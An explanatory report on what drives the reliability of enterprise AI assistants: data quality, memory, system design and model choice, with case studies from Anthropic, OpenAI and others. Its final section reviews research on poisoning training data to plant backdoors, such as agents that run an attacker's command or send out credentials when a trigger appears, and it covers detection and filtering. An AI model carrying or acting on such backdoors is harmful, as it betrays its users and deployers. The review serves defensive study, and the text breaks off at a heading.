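Suppose 10 of every 100 questions lead the assistant to a false document, and in 4 of those cases it can also reach something that contradicts the document. A weak model that detects a quarter of contradictions catches 1 of the 10 errors, and a strong model that detects three-quarters catches 3. If the company dates its policies and links each one to its replacement, so that 8 of the 10 errors leave a visible contradiction, the weak model catches 2 and the strong one 6. Better records therefore raise the stronger model's advantage from 2 extra errors caught to 4. Going from 1 error caught to 6 takes both changes, so the data view and the model view each explain only part of the improvement.

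A model that notices a contradiction may still resolve it incorrectly. Ross and colleagues review research suggesting that models often weigh documents differently from how a careful employee would. Wan and colleagues found that when documents conflict, models favour the one most relevant to the question and largely ignore signs of credibility, such as who published it. Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a single source word for word swayed models as strongly as real agreement among several sources. In another experiment, paraphrased copies of one claim changed a model's answer more readily than the same number of different documents.

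This matters in ordinary offices because old documents get copied. A superseded policy may remain in a training handbook, three saved emails and a slide deck, while the new one is in only one place. A person who knows how offices work treats the five copies as one old source. A model that counts them separately may answer "$300" because the old figure appears more often. Deleting the old copies would fix the problem for any model, and better training might fix it for future models.

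Ross and colleagues' own experiment shows that repetition and real corroboration can have different effects, though it included no false documents. They gave small models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, up to five documents that all supported the same answer. Exact copies and paraphrases of one document did not significantly improve accuracy, but documents of different kinds, such as a news report and a blog post about the same event, improved it by 17% to 47%. The difference remained when they excluded documents that contained the answer in nearly the same words. A corpus may therefore benefit more from several independently written accounts of a fact than from copies of one. The leading models are far larger and may need the extra accounts less.

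When a document is false, a model that sticks closely to its sources will repeat an error that a sloppier model might have missed by chance. This is a poor reason to prefer the sloppier model, but it explains why upgrading a company's model may not improve its answers to questions whose documents are out of date. Documents can go out of date quickly, as the guidance for Anthropic's data assistant did.

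### Memory that goes wrong by itself

Stored memories raise the same problems as documents, with the added difficulty that the model usually writes them. Attackers can plant false memories, but ordinary use also produces them. Errors can enter when the system writes, condenses, updates or looks up an entry.

The first kind of error is a misunderstanding. For example, a customer asks what the refund limit would be under a Plus contract, and the assistant stores "customer has a Plus contract". A stronger model is less likely to make this mistake. But once the entry exists, even the strongest model may believe it in a later session, because the entry is clear and nothing there contradicts it. A stronger model therefore helps most when it writes the memory, while it can still check the entry against the conversation.

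When each summary is based on the last one, the losses accumulate. Suppose a harness condenses its notes this way after every session, and the model keeps any given detail 95% of the time. The chance that the detail survives ten rounds is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A better model that keeps details 99% of the time would raise this to about 90%. But if the harness stored the original conversations and wrote each summary from them, even the weaker model would have a 95% chance of keeping the detail, which is higher than the better model's chance without the originals.

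Experiments within single sessions show that the effect of condensing is hard to predict. Wang and colleagues found that automatic summaries of patient histories helped one model and hurt another. Li and colleagues tested five ways of managing the context of GPT-5.4 nano as it searched. It answered 72 of 100 questions correctly with no management, 77 when old search results were cleared from the context, and 73 when summaries were also added. With only 100 questions, these differences may be due to chance. The version that kept the most evidence in the context until the end scored 75, so keeping more did not reliably lead to better answers. Discarding material is riskier in a memory kept for later use than in a single search, though, because the future questions are unknown.

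Updating fails when a recorded fact changes but its entry stays the same. If a customer moves from a Plus contract to a basic one, the assistant can add a second entry that conflicts with the first, or it can replace the first. Keeping both lets a later model compare their dates, if they have any. Replacing the first removes the conflict, but if the assistant has misunderstood the change, it also destroys the evidence that would have revealed the error. Keeping the old entry but marking it as replaced avoids both problems, and even a modest model can then identify the current entry.

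Recall errors follow the same formula as document search, with s as the chance that the right memory reaches the context. They can be harder to avoid because the question may give no hint that a memory is relevant. An employee who asks the assistant to send a customer the usual form doesn't mention that the customer moved last month. A model that can search its memory has to infer that the address may have changed. A stronger model may be better at this, but a harness that always loads the customer's current details would remove the need for that inference.

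False memories can also reinforce themselves. Suppose the assistant reads the mistaken entry about the Plus contract, uses it in an answer, and then saves a summary of that session. The store now holds a second, newer entry that repeats the mistake. If models treat repetition as confirmation, as the research on conflicting documents suggests, the error will become harder to correct each time the assistant uses it. A record of where each entry came from would show that both go back to the same misunderstanding.

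The *GateMem* results allow a limited comparison between the effects of the model and the memory system. In the office setting, giving GPT-5.4 policy-aware retrieval instead of the whole history lowered its rate of access violations by 14 percentage points. With that retrieval, using GPT-5.4 instead of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite lowered the rate by 24.5 points. Changing the model made the larger difference, but the gap between two leading models would probably be smaller. The tests also include people trying to trick the assistant, so they don't measure how often a memory system fails when everyone is honest.

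A model upgrade improves new memories more than old ones. Suppose an assistant has stored 10,000 entries and 5% are false. The company switches to a model that gets only 1% wrong, and the assistant stores another 10,000. The store then holds 600 false entries, 500 of them written by the old model. The new model may detect some of these errors when other records contradict them. It can correct the rest only if the company kept the original conversations and has the new model go through them.

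## What enterprise deployments show

In June 2026, Anthropic published how often its data assistant was right and what happened when the company changed one part of the system and left the rest alone. Few companies publish accuracy figures, and fewer publish this kind of comparison. Software vendors have since used the account to argue that data matters more than models, so Anthropic's tests are worth examining.

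### Anthropic's data assistant

To answer a question, Claude writes a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, runs it on the company's data warehouse and reports the result. According to Anthropic, writing the query is easy once Claude knows which of many similar tables and columns to use. A faulty program often crashes or fails a test, but a query on the wrong table returns a plausible number.

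Anthropic attributes the great majority of wrong answers to ambiguity, staleness or failed retrieval. A question is ambiguous when several fields could answer it. "Active users", for example, may or may not include fraudulent accounts, and could cover a day or a month. Staleness occurs when tables and definitions change but the assistant's instructions don't. Retrieval fails when the right field exists and is accurately described, but the assistant doesn't find it among possibly millions of others. Anthropic says the most common failure by far is choosing the wrong table or definition from several plausible ones, but it gives no percentages.

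All three causes involve the state of the data, but a better model could help with some of them. It might have the employee clarify which users she means, or search longer before choosing a table. But it could do little about a definition that changed yesterday if nobody recorded the change.

Anthropic guards against ambiguity mainly by keeping a small set of approved tables, retiring near-duplicates and adding a semantic layer, which stores one official definition of each business metric. When the assistant looks up "weekly active users", the layer supplies the right tables and filters, so the assistant gets the same number as every dashboard in the company. Anthropic tried having a language model write these definitions from raw tables and past queries. The results looked plausible but repeated the ambiguities they were supposed to remove, and the assistant did worse with them than with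 a smaller set curated by people. Claude now drafts the documentation, and a person is responsible for each definition.

The skills are the assistant's instructions for using all this. One skill directs it to the semantic layer first and, if the layer doesn't cover the question, to about 30 reference files. These files explain what a row in each table represents and which mistakes to avoid. Another skill lists the steps a senior analyst would take, from clarifying the question to having a second copy of Claude challenge the draft answer.

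To find out which parts helped, Anthropic kept its test questions fixed and changed one component at a time. These are the main results, along with a decline it observed over the assistant's first month:

| Condition | Accuracy on Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|
| No skills | Never above 21% |
| With skills | Above 95% overall, about 99% in some subject areas |
| Raw access to thousands of past queries | Changed by less than one point |
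| One month without systematic upkeep | Fell from about 95% to about 65% |
| Second copy of Claude challenges each answer | Rose by 6% |
| Cheaper model does the challenging | Lost most of that gain |

The past queries contained most of the answers the assistant was missing, yet it was no more likely to correct its mistakes on those questions than on the others. Anthropic now turns old queries into organized reference files instead. Adding documentation didn't always help either, and three rounds of additions in a row made the assistant less accurate.

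The decline over a month, as the tables changed and the reference files didn't, is the best evidence that upkeep matters. This wasn't a controlled experiment, so something else may have contributed, but outdated files are a plausible explanation. To prevent a repeat, Anthropic now keeps the files in the same code repository as the table definitions, and an automatic check flags any change to a reporting table that doesn't include a change to the skills. About 90% of changes to the data model now come with a change to a skill.

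The review step used 32% more tokens and made answers 72% slower. The only published comparison between models in the account is for this step, and the choice of model mattered. Switching to the cheaper reviewer saved hardly any time.

### What the 95% leaves open

Claude wrote some of Anthropic's test questions from existing dashboards, and people checked those. It wrote others from company roadmaps and table documentation. Questions based on the documentation are probably easier for an assistant that reads it. Anthropic also required the assistant to score about 90% on the tests for each subject area before launch, so the responsible staff fixed the reference files until it passed. The assistant may therefore score lower on new questions. Anthropic says a high score shows only that there are no obvious gaps.

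In daily use, Anthropic tracks how often employees correct the assistant. This misses wrong numbers that look right and that nobody questions, a problem for which Anthropic says it has no robust solution. It also reports that Claude handles 95% of business analytics queries, which measures use and is easy to confuse with the accuracy figure.

The account doesn't compare main models either. Suppose a 2024 model had scored 10% without skills and 50% with them, compared with 21% and 95% for the current model. Skills would then add 40 points for the old model and 74 for the new one, while switching to the new model would add 11 points without skills and 45 with them. Someone could cite the 74 points as evidence for the data view or the 45 as evidence for the model view, but each gain would depend partly on the other factor. Anthropic published scores only for its current setup, so outsiders can't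 calculate how much the model contributed.

Skills also combine data with system design. Anthropic's published outline of its main skill includes the meanings of business terms, the default time zone and a guide to tables, which belong to data governance. It also includes the order of the assistant's steps, rebuttals to excuses for skipping the semantic layer and a required review of every query, which belong to the design of the system. The review added about 6%, so most of the rise from 21% to 95% came from something else in the skills. No published test separates the effect of the definitions from that of the procedures.

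### How vendors retold the result

AtScale, which sells semantic layers, claims in *How Anthropic’s AI Accuracy Went from 21% to 95%* that Anthropic's AI answered correctly 21% of the time "without a semantic layer" and 95% of the time with one. Anthropic reports no such comparison, since the 21% is the score without skills. AtScale later argues in the same article that what Anthropic built "isn't really a semantic layer" but a set of skills, and that other companies need a real semantic layer. If that is true, the rise to 95% can't be evidence for a semantic layer.

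AtScale also reports that its own product raised an agent's accuracy at a large bank from about 70% to 100%. It doesn't say how many questions were in the test or which model answered them.

Collibra's *Why AI agents fail* instead attributes the improvement to governed data, which Collibra's software provides. It describes the 21% as the score on "raw, ungoverned data" and calls the difference a governance gap, not a model gap. But Anthropic treats its governed tables and its skills as separate layers, and gives no score for the assistant without the governed tables. So the model may well have been reading governed tables when it scored 21%.

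*Anthropic Reports Claude Now Handles 95% of Internal Analytics Queries*, from the trade site InfoQ, is more careful, but it still reports that Anthropic credits the result more to governance and definitions than to advances in models. That is a fair summary of Anthropic's opinion, but Anthropic's tests don't establish whether it is correct. None of the three articles mentions what happened when Anthropic switched to a cheaper reviewer.

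### OpenAI's data agent

OpenAI built a similar agent for its own staff and met many of the same problems. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes a platform with 70,000 datasets, many of them nearly alike. For instance, some tables include logged-out ChatGPT users and others don't. The agent, which ran on GPT-5.2, draws on descriptions written by experts, company documents, past queries and stored corrections. It also reads the code that produces each table, because the code shows what the table leaves out.

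The stored corrections are a rare first-hand example of memory helping a deployed system. The agent once couldn't isolate the users in a particular experiment because it didn't know the exact text to filter by. With that text in memory, later answers started from the right filter. On another question, about daily users of an image tool, the agent worked for more than 22 minutes without memory but finished in 82 seconds with it. Xu and colleagues chose this example, and it measures speed. They continuously test the agent against manually written queries but don't publish its accuracy.

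The agent asks users before it saves a correction, and people can edit what it has stored. Users can therefore catch a misunderstanding before the agent saves it, although a user who doesn't know the data may approve a mistake.

Emma Tang, who leads data infrastructure at OpenAI, told VentureBeat that data governance is "really important" for such agents, and that the agents do better with a few accurate pieces of context than with everything available. She also said that most past queries are useless as guidance, which fits Anthropic's experiment. VentureBeat concluded that companies need better data rather than better models.

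But Tang also said the model would decide too quickly that it had found the right table, which she called "a really big problem". Her team changed the design to control this weakness, instructing the model to compare more tables before starting. The weakness mattered because so many tables looked alike, so a more cautious model or fewer duplicate tables might each have reduced the same errors. Xu and colleagues also found that rigid instructions made results worse, and that the agent did better when they gave it a goal and let GPT-5 choose the steps. A weaker model might not have chosen the steps as well.

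### What the builders of deployed agents report

Anthropic and OpenAI have unusually good access to models. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied a wider range of organisations. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams whose agents did work such as handling insurance claims and diagnosing software failures. They also surveyed 306 people who build agents and analysed the answers about 86 systems that were in use or in trials.

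Most of these teams achieved reliability by limiting what the agent could do. Of the surveyed systems, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied on people to check the output. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams set the main sequence of tasks in advance. Pan and colleagues conclude that practitioners get reliability more from system design than from changes to the model, which supports the design view.

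The interviews still suggest that the choice of model matters. Seventeen of the 20 teams used closed models from commercial suppliers, and teams typically tried the most powerful ones they could get and picked whichever did best. Where an agent saves the time of doctors or senior engineers, the price of the model hardly matters. Upgrading to a better model could also make an existing system worse until someone adjusted the rest of it, because teams had tuned their instructions and tests to one model's behavior. One team kept old models running alongside new ones for this reason.

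The study provides little evidence about how often bad data causes failures. When the researchers asked people to rank their challenges, only 29 answered, and 38% of them put "core technical performance" first. This category includes reliability itself, so the result doesn't show whether the model, the data or the design is responsible. The next categories included "data and model integrity", which combines poor data with changes in the model. Only one person (3%) put "transparency and governance" first, but that category covers explanations, bias and accountability, so the low figure isn't evidence that data governance is unimportant.

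Pan and colleagues' sample is also selective, because they found many participants through professional contacts and studied systems that had reached users or were about to. If failed projects limited their agents just as strictly, the limits don't explain why the systems in the study succeeded.

### Legal research tools in 2024

Independent tests of commercial products are rare. The best known is *Hallucination-Free?*, in which Magesh, Surani and colleagues put more than 200 legal questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in 2024. Both companies had promoted their tools as a way to avoid invented citations. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%, and GPT-4, without a legal database,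 on 43%. The products and models have changed since, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

Retrieval from a professional database evidently helped, but many errors remained. The database companies employ lawyers to edit and classify their collections, so their documents were probably better organized than almost any ordinary company's. This suggests that a well-kept corpus is not enough to make a system reliable.

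In one wrong answer about abortion law, Lexis+ AI stated the "undue burden" test from a 1992 Supreme Court case that the Court had overruled in 2022. LexisNexis has long sold a service that marks overruled cases, so the company had the information needed to avoid the mistake. Either the search didn't return the newer case or the model didn't use it properly, and outsiders can't tell which.

The study can't show whether the model or the data contributed more, either. The products differed in their models, search methods and collections, so a 16-point difference between two of them could come from any of these.

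### When permissions or old copies are at fault

Investigators can trace some failures in deployed systems with more certainty, because the system revealed information it should never have been able to access. In February 2025, the security company Lasso reported that Microsoft's Copilot chatbot was revealing code from private GitHub repositories. Lasso had noticed Copilot returning material from one of Lasso's own repositories, which had briefly been public by mistake. GitHub showed outsiders an error page for the repository, but Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had kept a copy that Copilot could still read.

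Lasso then checked repositories that had been public at some point in 2024 but that their owners had since deleted or made private. Copilot could still reach more than 20,000 of them. The fault was an outdated copy with outdated permissions. The evidence for this is good, because Lasso knew when its own repository had changed status and could repeat the result with others. A stronger model would probably have revealed the same code, since nothing in the copy showed that the owner had withdrawn it.

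A few months later, Asana, which makes project management software, shut down a new service that connected AI tools to its customers' data. A bug could have let users at one company see another company's information, potentially affecting about 1,000 customers. Like the earlier cases, this one did not require an attacker. The evidence for the cause is Asana's own inspection of its software, just as Microsoft's own notice is the evidence for why Copilot used confidential emails against its customers' settings. A supplier is in the best position to find such a bug but also has a reason to describe it narrowly.

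One of the two main ways companies control what an assistant can read is to give it the permissions of the employee who asks. OpenAI's data agent works this way, so in principle it can't fetch anything that employee couldn't open herself. One team told Pan and colleagues that it also copied users' permissions, but that its agent could get around them when tools and documents had conflicting settings.

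Anthropic gave its assistant in Slack, a workplace chat program, a shared account. Peng and Zhao (2026), in *Self-service data analytics in Slack*, explain that anyone who can address the assistant can ask about everything the account can read, so the data team treats adding the assistant to a channel as giving every member access to that data. The account can't read raw data or columns marked as personal information. Claude suggests which new columns to mark, and a person decides. A shared account is simpler than checking each user's rights, but a personal column left unmarked would be visible to everyone who can address the assistant.

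Peng and Zhao also describe how stale content does more harm in a chat than on a dashboard. An analyst who sees a trend on a dashboard may notice that the latest figure is implausible, but a colleague who gets a single number in a chat has nothing to compare it with and will probably accept it. The Slack assistant therefore rereads the skill files for every conversation and includes in each answer any open warnings about the quality of the data it used.

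An assistant can sometimes detect bad data when a company gives it access to the right evidence. At OpenAI, an employee asked why use of connectors, which link ChatGPT to other services, had dropped in December 2025. The data agent replied that the drop wasn't real. A logging fault had begun on 13 November, and connector use was no longer being counted in the old records. The model had to connect the fault to the apparent drop, but it could do so only because it had access to more than the faulty count.

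### Surveys and forecasts

People who argue about why AI projects fail usually cite surveys, which have much larger samples than case studies. But most surveys ask what people think the obstacles are. Suppose 80% of companies with failed AI projects say their data is poor, and 80% of companies with successful projects say the same. Poor data then doesn't explain why some projects failed and others succeeded. Even if companies with failed projects reported poor data more often, the reason could be that their managers looked harder for something to blame.

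The claim that 95% of corporate AI projects fail comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by Challapally, Pease and colleagues for MIT's Project NANDA. They interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 public AI projects. For AI tools built for a specific task, they estimated that 60% of organisations had evaluated one, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into successful use. So a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded, and the 95% includes the 80% that never ran one.

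The report blames tools that don't learn from feedback or remember context, which is an argument about memory. TechTarget's *Why enterprise AI initiatives fail without governance* presents the number as a 95% failure rate for pilots. It acknowledges unclear business cases, integration problems and rising costs, but argues that missing governance underlies many of the failures. The two publications use the same figure to support different explanations, neither of which the study measured. Pan and colleagues describe the study as one of economic viability from the viewpoint of business executives. Executives may not know why a system gave wrong answers, even though they know whether the project paid off.

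Gartner, a research and advisory firm, predicts in *Lack of AI-Ready Data Puts AI Projects at Risk* (2025) that through 2026, organisations will abandon 60% of AI projects "unsupported by AI-ready data". TechTarget's *AI data governance guidance that gets you to the finish line* drops that condition and reports that organisations will abandon 60% of all AI projects because of inadequate data management. If 40 of a company's 100 projects lacked suitable data, Gartner's forecast would mean that the company abandons 24 of those 40 for any reason, while TechTarget's version would mean that it abandons 60 of the 100 because of inadequate data management.

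The forecast also doesn't say how often companies abandon projects that do have suitable data. If that rate is also 60%, data readiness makes no difference. Gartner doesn't explain how it arrived at the number. The survey published with it asked 1,203 data management leaders in July 2024 about their companies' practices, and 63% either said they lacked the right ones for AI or weren't sure. The survey didn't follow any projects to see what became of them.

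Gartner (2024) predicted that companies would abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects after an initial trial, citing poor data quality, weak risk controls, rising costs and unclear business value. It didn't say how much each would contribute. Abandonment is also a poor measure of reliability, since a company may drop an accurate system that costs too much.

Cloudera, which sells data management software, surveyed nearly 1,500 IT leaders in 14 countries about AI agents in early 2025. Of these, 53% named data privacy as an obstacle to adoption, 40% named integration with existing systems, and 39% named the cost of implementation. Because these answers are about adoption, they don't show what caused errors in agents already in use. Privacy concerns, for example, can delay a project even if the agent would have been accurate.

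The consultancy McKinsey's latest survey is more recent and has more questions about results. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports answers that 1,719 people gave in May and June 2026. They came from 97 countries, and 36% worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Thirty-seven percent said AI had raised their organisation's operating profit at least a little, about the same share as a year earlier. One in five said running costs had limited their use of AI.

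Tinkoff and colleagues compared 92 "high performers", who attributed at least 5% of profit to AI and called its value significant, with 1,429 others. High performers more often had a semantic layer or a similar map of their company's data. But they also more often had committed leaders, larger AI budgets and ways to measure results. Nearly three-quarters had fundamentally redesigned their workflows, compared with a quarter of the others. A survey taken at one moment can't separate the effects of these practices, and a company that already profits from AI can more easily afford a semantic layer. The respondents also judged both the practices and the profits, so an enthusiastic manager might overrate both.

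Gartner (2026) found a similar association in a survey of 353 data and AI leaders at the end of 2025. Organisations that reported successful AI projects spent up to four times as large a share of revenue on "foundational areas" as those with poor results. These areas include data quality and governance, but also staff skills and change management, so a company could fit the pattern by spending mostly on training.

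## How poisoned training data gets into the weights

Surveys about data readiness cover a company's own records. Any model the company licenses was also trained on data, which the supplier collected and the company has probably never seen.

In pretraining, a developer feeds a model huge amounts of text, mostly from the web, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the model better at predicting the next token. Fine-tuning continues the process with a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. The finished weights combine all these adjustments. If enough of the training text gives a false drug dose, the model may repeat that dose even though no document in the company's corpus contains it. An investigator could correctly blame either the model or the data, since the error is in the weights but came from the training text.

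Attackers can publish poisoned text on the web and hope that a developer collects it for pretraining. Fine-tuning data is usually private, so they need access to poison it, for instance as contractors who write examples. They can also fine-tune a model themselves and offer it for download.

Many poisoning attacks are meant to create a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a strange string of characters, a name or a date. Backdoors are hard to find because testers don't know the trigger. If one prompt in a million contains it, a test with 10,000 randomly chosen prompts has about a 1% chance of including it.

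### The 250-document result

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The paper gives evidence against researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a certain share of the training data. The team trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data.

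Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. To detect gibberish, they measured perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents, the increase was over 200 at all four model sizes, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

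The larger models trained on much more clean text, about 20 tokens for every parameter. A poisoned document contained 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them contained 420,000. The last column shows how many documents an attacker would need if success depended on the share that worked for the smallest model:

| Model | Training data | Share made up by 250 poisoned documents | Documents needed for a 0.0035% share |
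|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | About 5,400 |

For a training set of 10 trillion tokens, the same share would require about 208,000 documents. If an attack's success depended on the share of poisoned documents, larger training sets would protect models, because an attacker would have to plant more documents. If a constant number is enough, the attacker's work stays the same as training sets grow, and he has more web pages where he could plant them.

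Clean text may offer little protection because it rarely contains the trigger. An article about plant cells, for example, doesn't teach the model what should follow a phrase that isn't in the article. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which could offset the extra clean data. However, when they further trained an already poisoned model on clean text only, the backdoor slowly weakened.

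The result has important limits. Gibberish is easy to teach and usually easy to notice. The largest model tested was small by commercial standards, and the researchers didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Anthropic also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting text into the training data, since someone who could guarantee that one page was included could make that page longer.

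Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text planted in public comments would get into training data. To avoid harming real websites, they inserted the comments into saved copies of web pages. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those got through an openly published set of filters. Multiplying these rates gives a success rate of about 0.13% per page, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the training data, which is feasible with automated posting. But the planted comments averaged only about 38 words, so 250 of them contain far less text than the 250 documents in the earlier experiment and might not be enough to have the same effect.

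### Whether the result extends to more harmful behaviour

An agent that runs an attacker's command can do much more damage than a chatbot that writes gibberish. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to create such an agent by poisoning only its pretraining data. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The poisoned documents stated in ordinary prose that a certain trigger called for a command that downloads and runs the attacker's software.

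One trigger was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could easily occur in that company's own requests. When poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the malicious command in about half of individual attempts at triggering requests. Over 32 attempts per request, it produced the command at least once for 92.7% of these requests, compared with 51.9% for the mid-sized model and 13.1% for the smallest. The larger models were therefore more vulnerable.

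But the attack needed far more than 250 documents. Hu and colleagues ran five tests with that number, and none of the resulting agents produced the command. Their documents were shorter, at about 200 tokens each, so their test of 2,500 documents is a fairer comparison with Souly and colleagues' 250, because it contained slightly more text. That test used a rare string as the trigger, and the largest agent produced the command for 1.4% of prompts, again counting a prompt if any of 32 attempts succeeded. Most of these tests used a single training run, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the results suggest that the amount of poison needed depends heavily on the behaviour the attacker wants.

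Graf and colleagues studied an attack that needs no trigger. They planted comments in the training data favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the training data raised the preference for the favoured company from 52.5% to 71.5%. After fine-tuning on clean data, the poisoned model was only 2.6 percentage points more biased than an unpoisoned one. The effect that survived fine-tuning was generally smaller in larger models, the reverse of what Hu and colleagues found.

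The kind of poison may explain part of the difference. When Hu and colleagues replaced their prose documents with sample conversations showing the malicious response, the largest agent's figure fell from 92.7% to 3.2%. They suspect that clean fine-tuning easily overwrites a pattern of response but doesn't correct a rule the model has learned as a fact. A company therefore can't assume that fine-tuning has removed the effects of poisoned pretraining data.

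### Poisoning during fine-tuning

In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples also matters more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how well the attack worked.

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) found the same for agents that steal passwords and other credentials. The agents worked normally until the system date reached 2026, then sent the user's credentials to an attacker while doing the requested task. In 161 training runs with different mixtures of clean and poisoned examples, training never produced the backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, but often did with 1,000 or more. Clean examples helped the attacker by keeping the backdoor hidden. When poisoned examples outnumbered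 clean ones, most of the successfully poisoned agents also misbehaved without the trigger, which makes them easier to catch.

The threshold can also be much lower. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), which tested small add-ons to a model's weights, the attack worked 31% of the time with 15 poisoned examples and 94% of the time with 24. Each attack may need a roughly constant number of examples, but that number differs between attacks, so a company can't use a single threshold to judge whether its data is safe.

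Adding clean data can make poisoned data take effect. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the model fine-tuned on those lists alone never answered in German. Another copy was fine-tuned on both those lists and 100,000 others that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. This copy gave German answers to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael.

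In a simplified version of their explanation, a is how strongly the model links German with the task of listing numbers, and b is how strongly it links German with the name Michael. Every poisoned example includes both the task and the name, so any a and b that add up to 1 will fit these examples, and training tends to make a the larger. The model is then unlikely to answer an unrelated question from Michael in German. The clean examples include the task but not the name or the German instruction, so they push a towards 0 and therefore b towards 1.

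A company that buys examples from several suppliers and tests each batch separately can miss a backdoor. A model trained on the combined data may have one even if a model trained on any single batch behaves normally.

### False medical facts

Poisoned data can also be ordinary false statements. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), published in Nature Medicine, simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular collection of training text. According to NYU Langone, replacing as little as 0.001% of the training data with medical misinformation significantly increased the risk of medical harm.

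That share would be 2.6 million tokens in the 260-billion-token training set from the earlier example, about six times as much poison as Souly and colleagues used. The two attacks had different goals, so the comparison doesn't show that misinformation always takes more text. Misinformation may do harm more often than a backdoor, because any patient's question about the subject could lead the model to repeat the false claim.

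The medical researchers proposed checking a model's answers against a knowledge graph, in this case a database of established medical relationships, such as which drugs treat which diseases. *Don't Trust Doctor LLM*, an article on the trade site Hackster, reports that this could catch about 90% of the harmful content. A hospital could run the check without access to the model's weights, but someone would have to keep the database accurate and up to date.

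### What filtering can do

Developers can remove unwanted text before training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering pretraining data can build tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A safeguard added after training may be easier to undo because the knowledge it covers is still in the weights. Filtering is meant to keep the model from learning it.

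Filtering out a dangerous subject is probably easier than filtering out poisoned documents. A developer can describe the subject in advance and accept that a few relevant documents will slip through. A poisoned document may look like a routine technical note, and a few may be enough for the attack to work. If an attacker gets 5,000 documents into a collection and the filter catches 95% of them, 250 remain, which is the number that worked in Souly and colleagues' experiment.

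Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments differently from the main text of a page and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post. This relies on where the text came from, so it can work even when the poison reads like ordinary writing. They also tested rewriting the training text with a language model, which some developers already do. Rewriting removed the signal from gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the planted false beliefs.

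Checking the training data can reveal problems that testing the finished model misses. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), one set of tests that examined only the models' answers detected the hidden behaviour at most 3.3% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 also screened the training data. When 12.5% of the examples were poisoned, five of the seven it rated most suspicious were poisoned. When about 3% were poisoned, one of the three it rated most suspicious was. Screening didn't find every poisoned example, but finding even one could prompt an investigation.

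*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) describes another way to remove poisoned data, in which the developer deliberately trains a strongly backdoored model. That model predicts poisoned examples unusually well, so the developer can use it to identify and remove them, then train a clean model on the rest. Anthropic thinks defenders have a general advantage here, because attackers have to commit to their poison before defenders inspect the data and the model.

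### Repairing a model and repairing a corpus

A company can often fix a poisoned document in its own corpus much faster than a supplier can fix poisoned weights:

| | Poisoned weights | Poisoned corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Who can detect the fault | A deployer may notice the behaviour, but usually only the developer can trace it to the training data | The deployer can inspect the documents and see which ones the assistant retrieved |
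| Who can repair it | The developer, or a deployer that did the fine-tuning | The deployer |
| How long repair takes | Hours to days for small models, and probably much longer for leading ones | Often minutes once someone finds the document, but longer if there are many copies |
| Who is affected | Potentially every customer using the model | Usually one company, unless several share the corpus |

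Hu and colleagues' training times give a rough idea of how long it takes to repair poisoned weights. Pretraining their largest model, which has 4 billion parameters, took 4.5 days on 16 specialised chips, and the later stages took about 17 hours. If the poison entered during fine-tuning, a developer could return to the clean pretrained weights and repeat only the later stages, but if it entered during pretraining, the developer might have to start again. Leading commercial models are much larger and would take far longer to retrain.

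Further training on clean data would cost less than retraining from scratch, but the developer may be unable to tell whether it removed the backdoor, because a model that behaves well without the trigger could still have it. A developer that retrains from scratch also has to find and remove the poisoned data first, or the new model will learn from it too.

Fewer customers would be harmed than could be affected, because a backdoor that responds to one company's file paths may do nothing to anyone else. A poisoned corpus can also affect many companies if it is a public website that their assistants search.

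### What a deployer can govern

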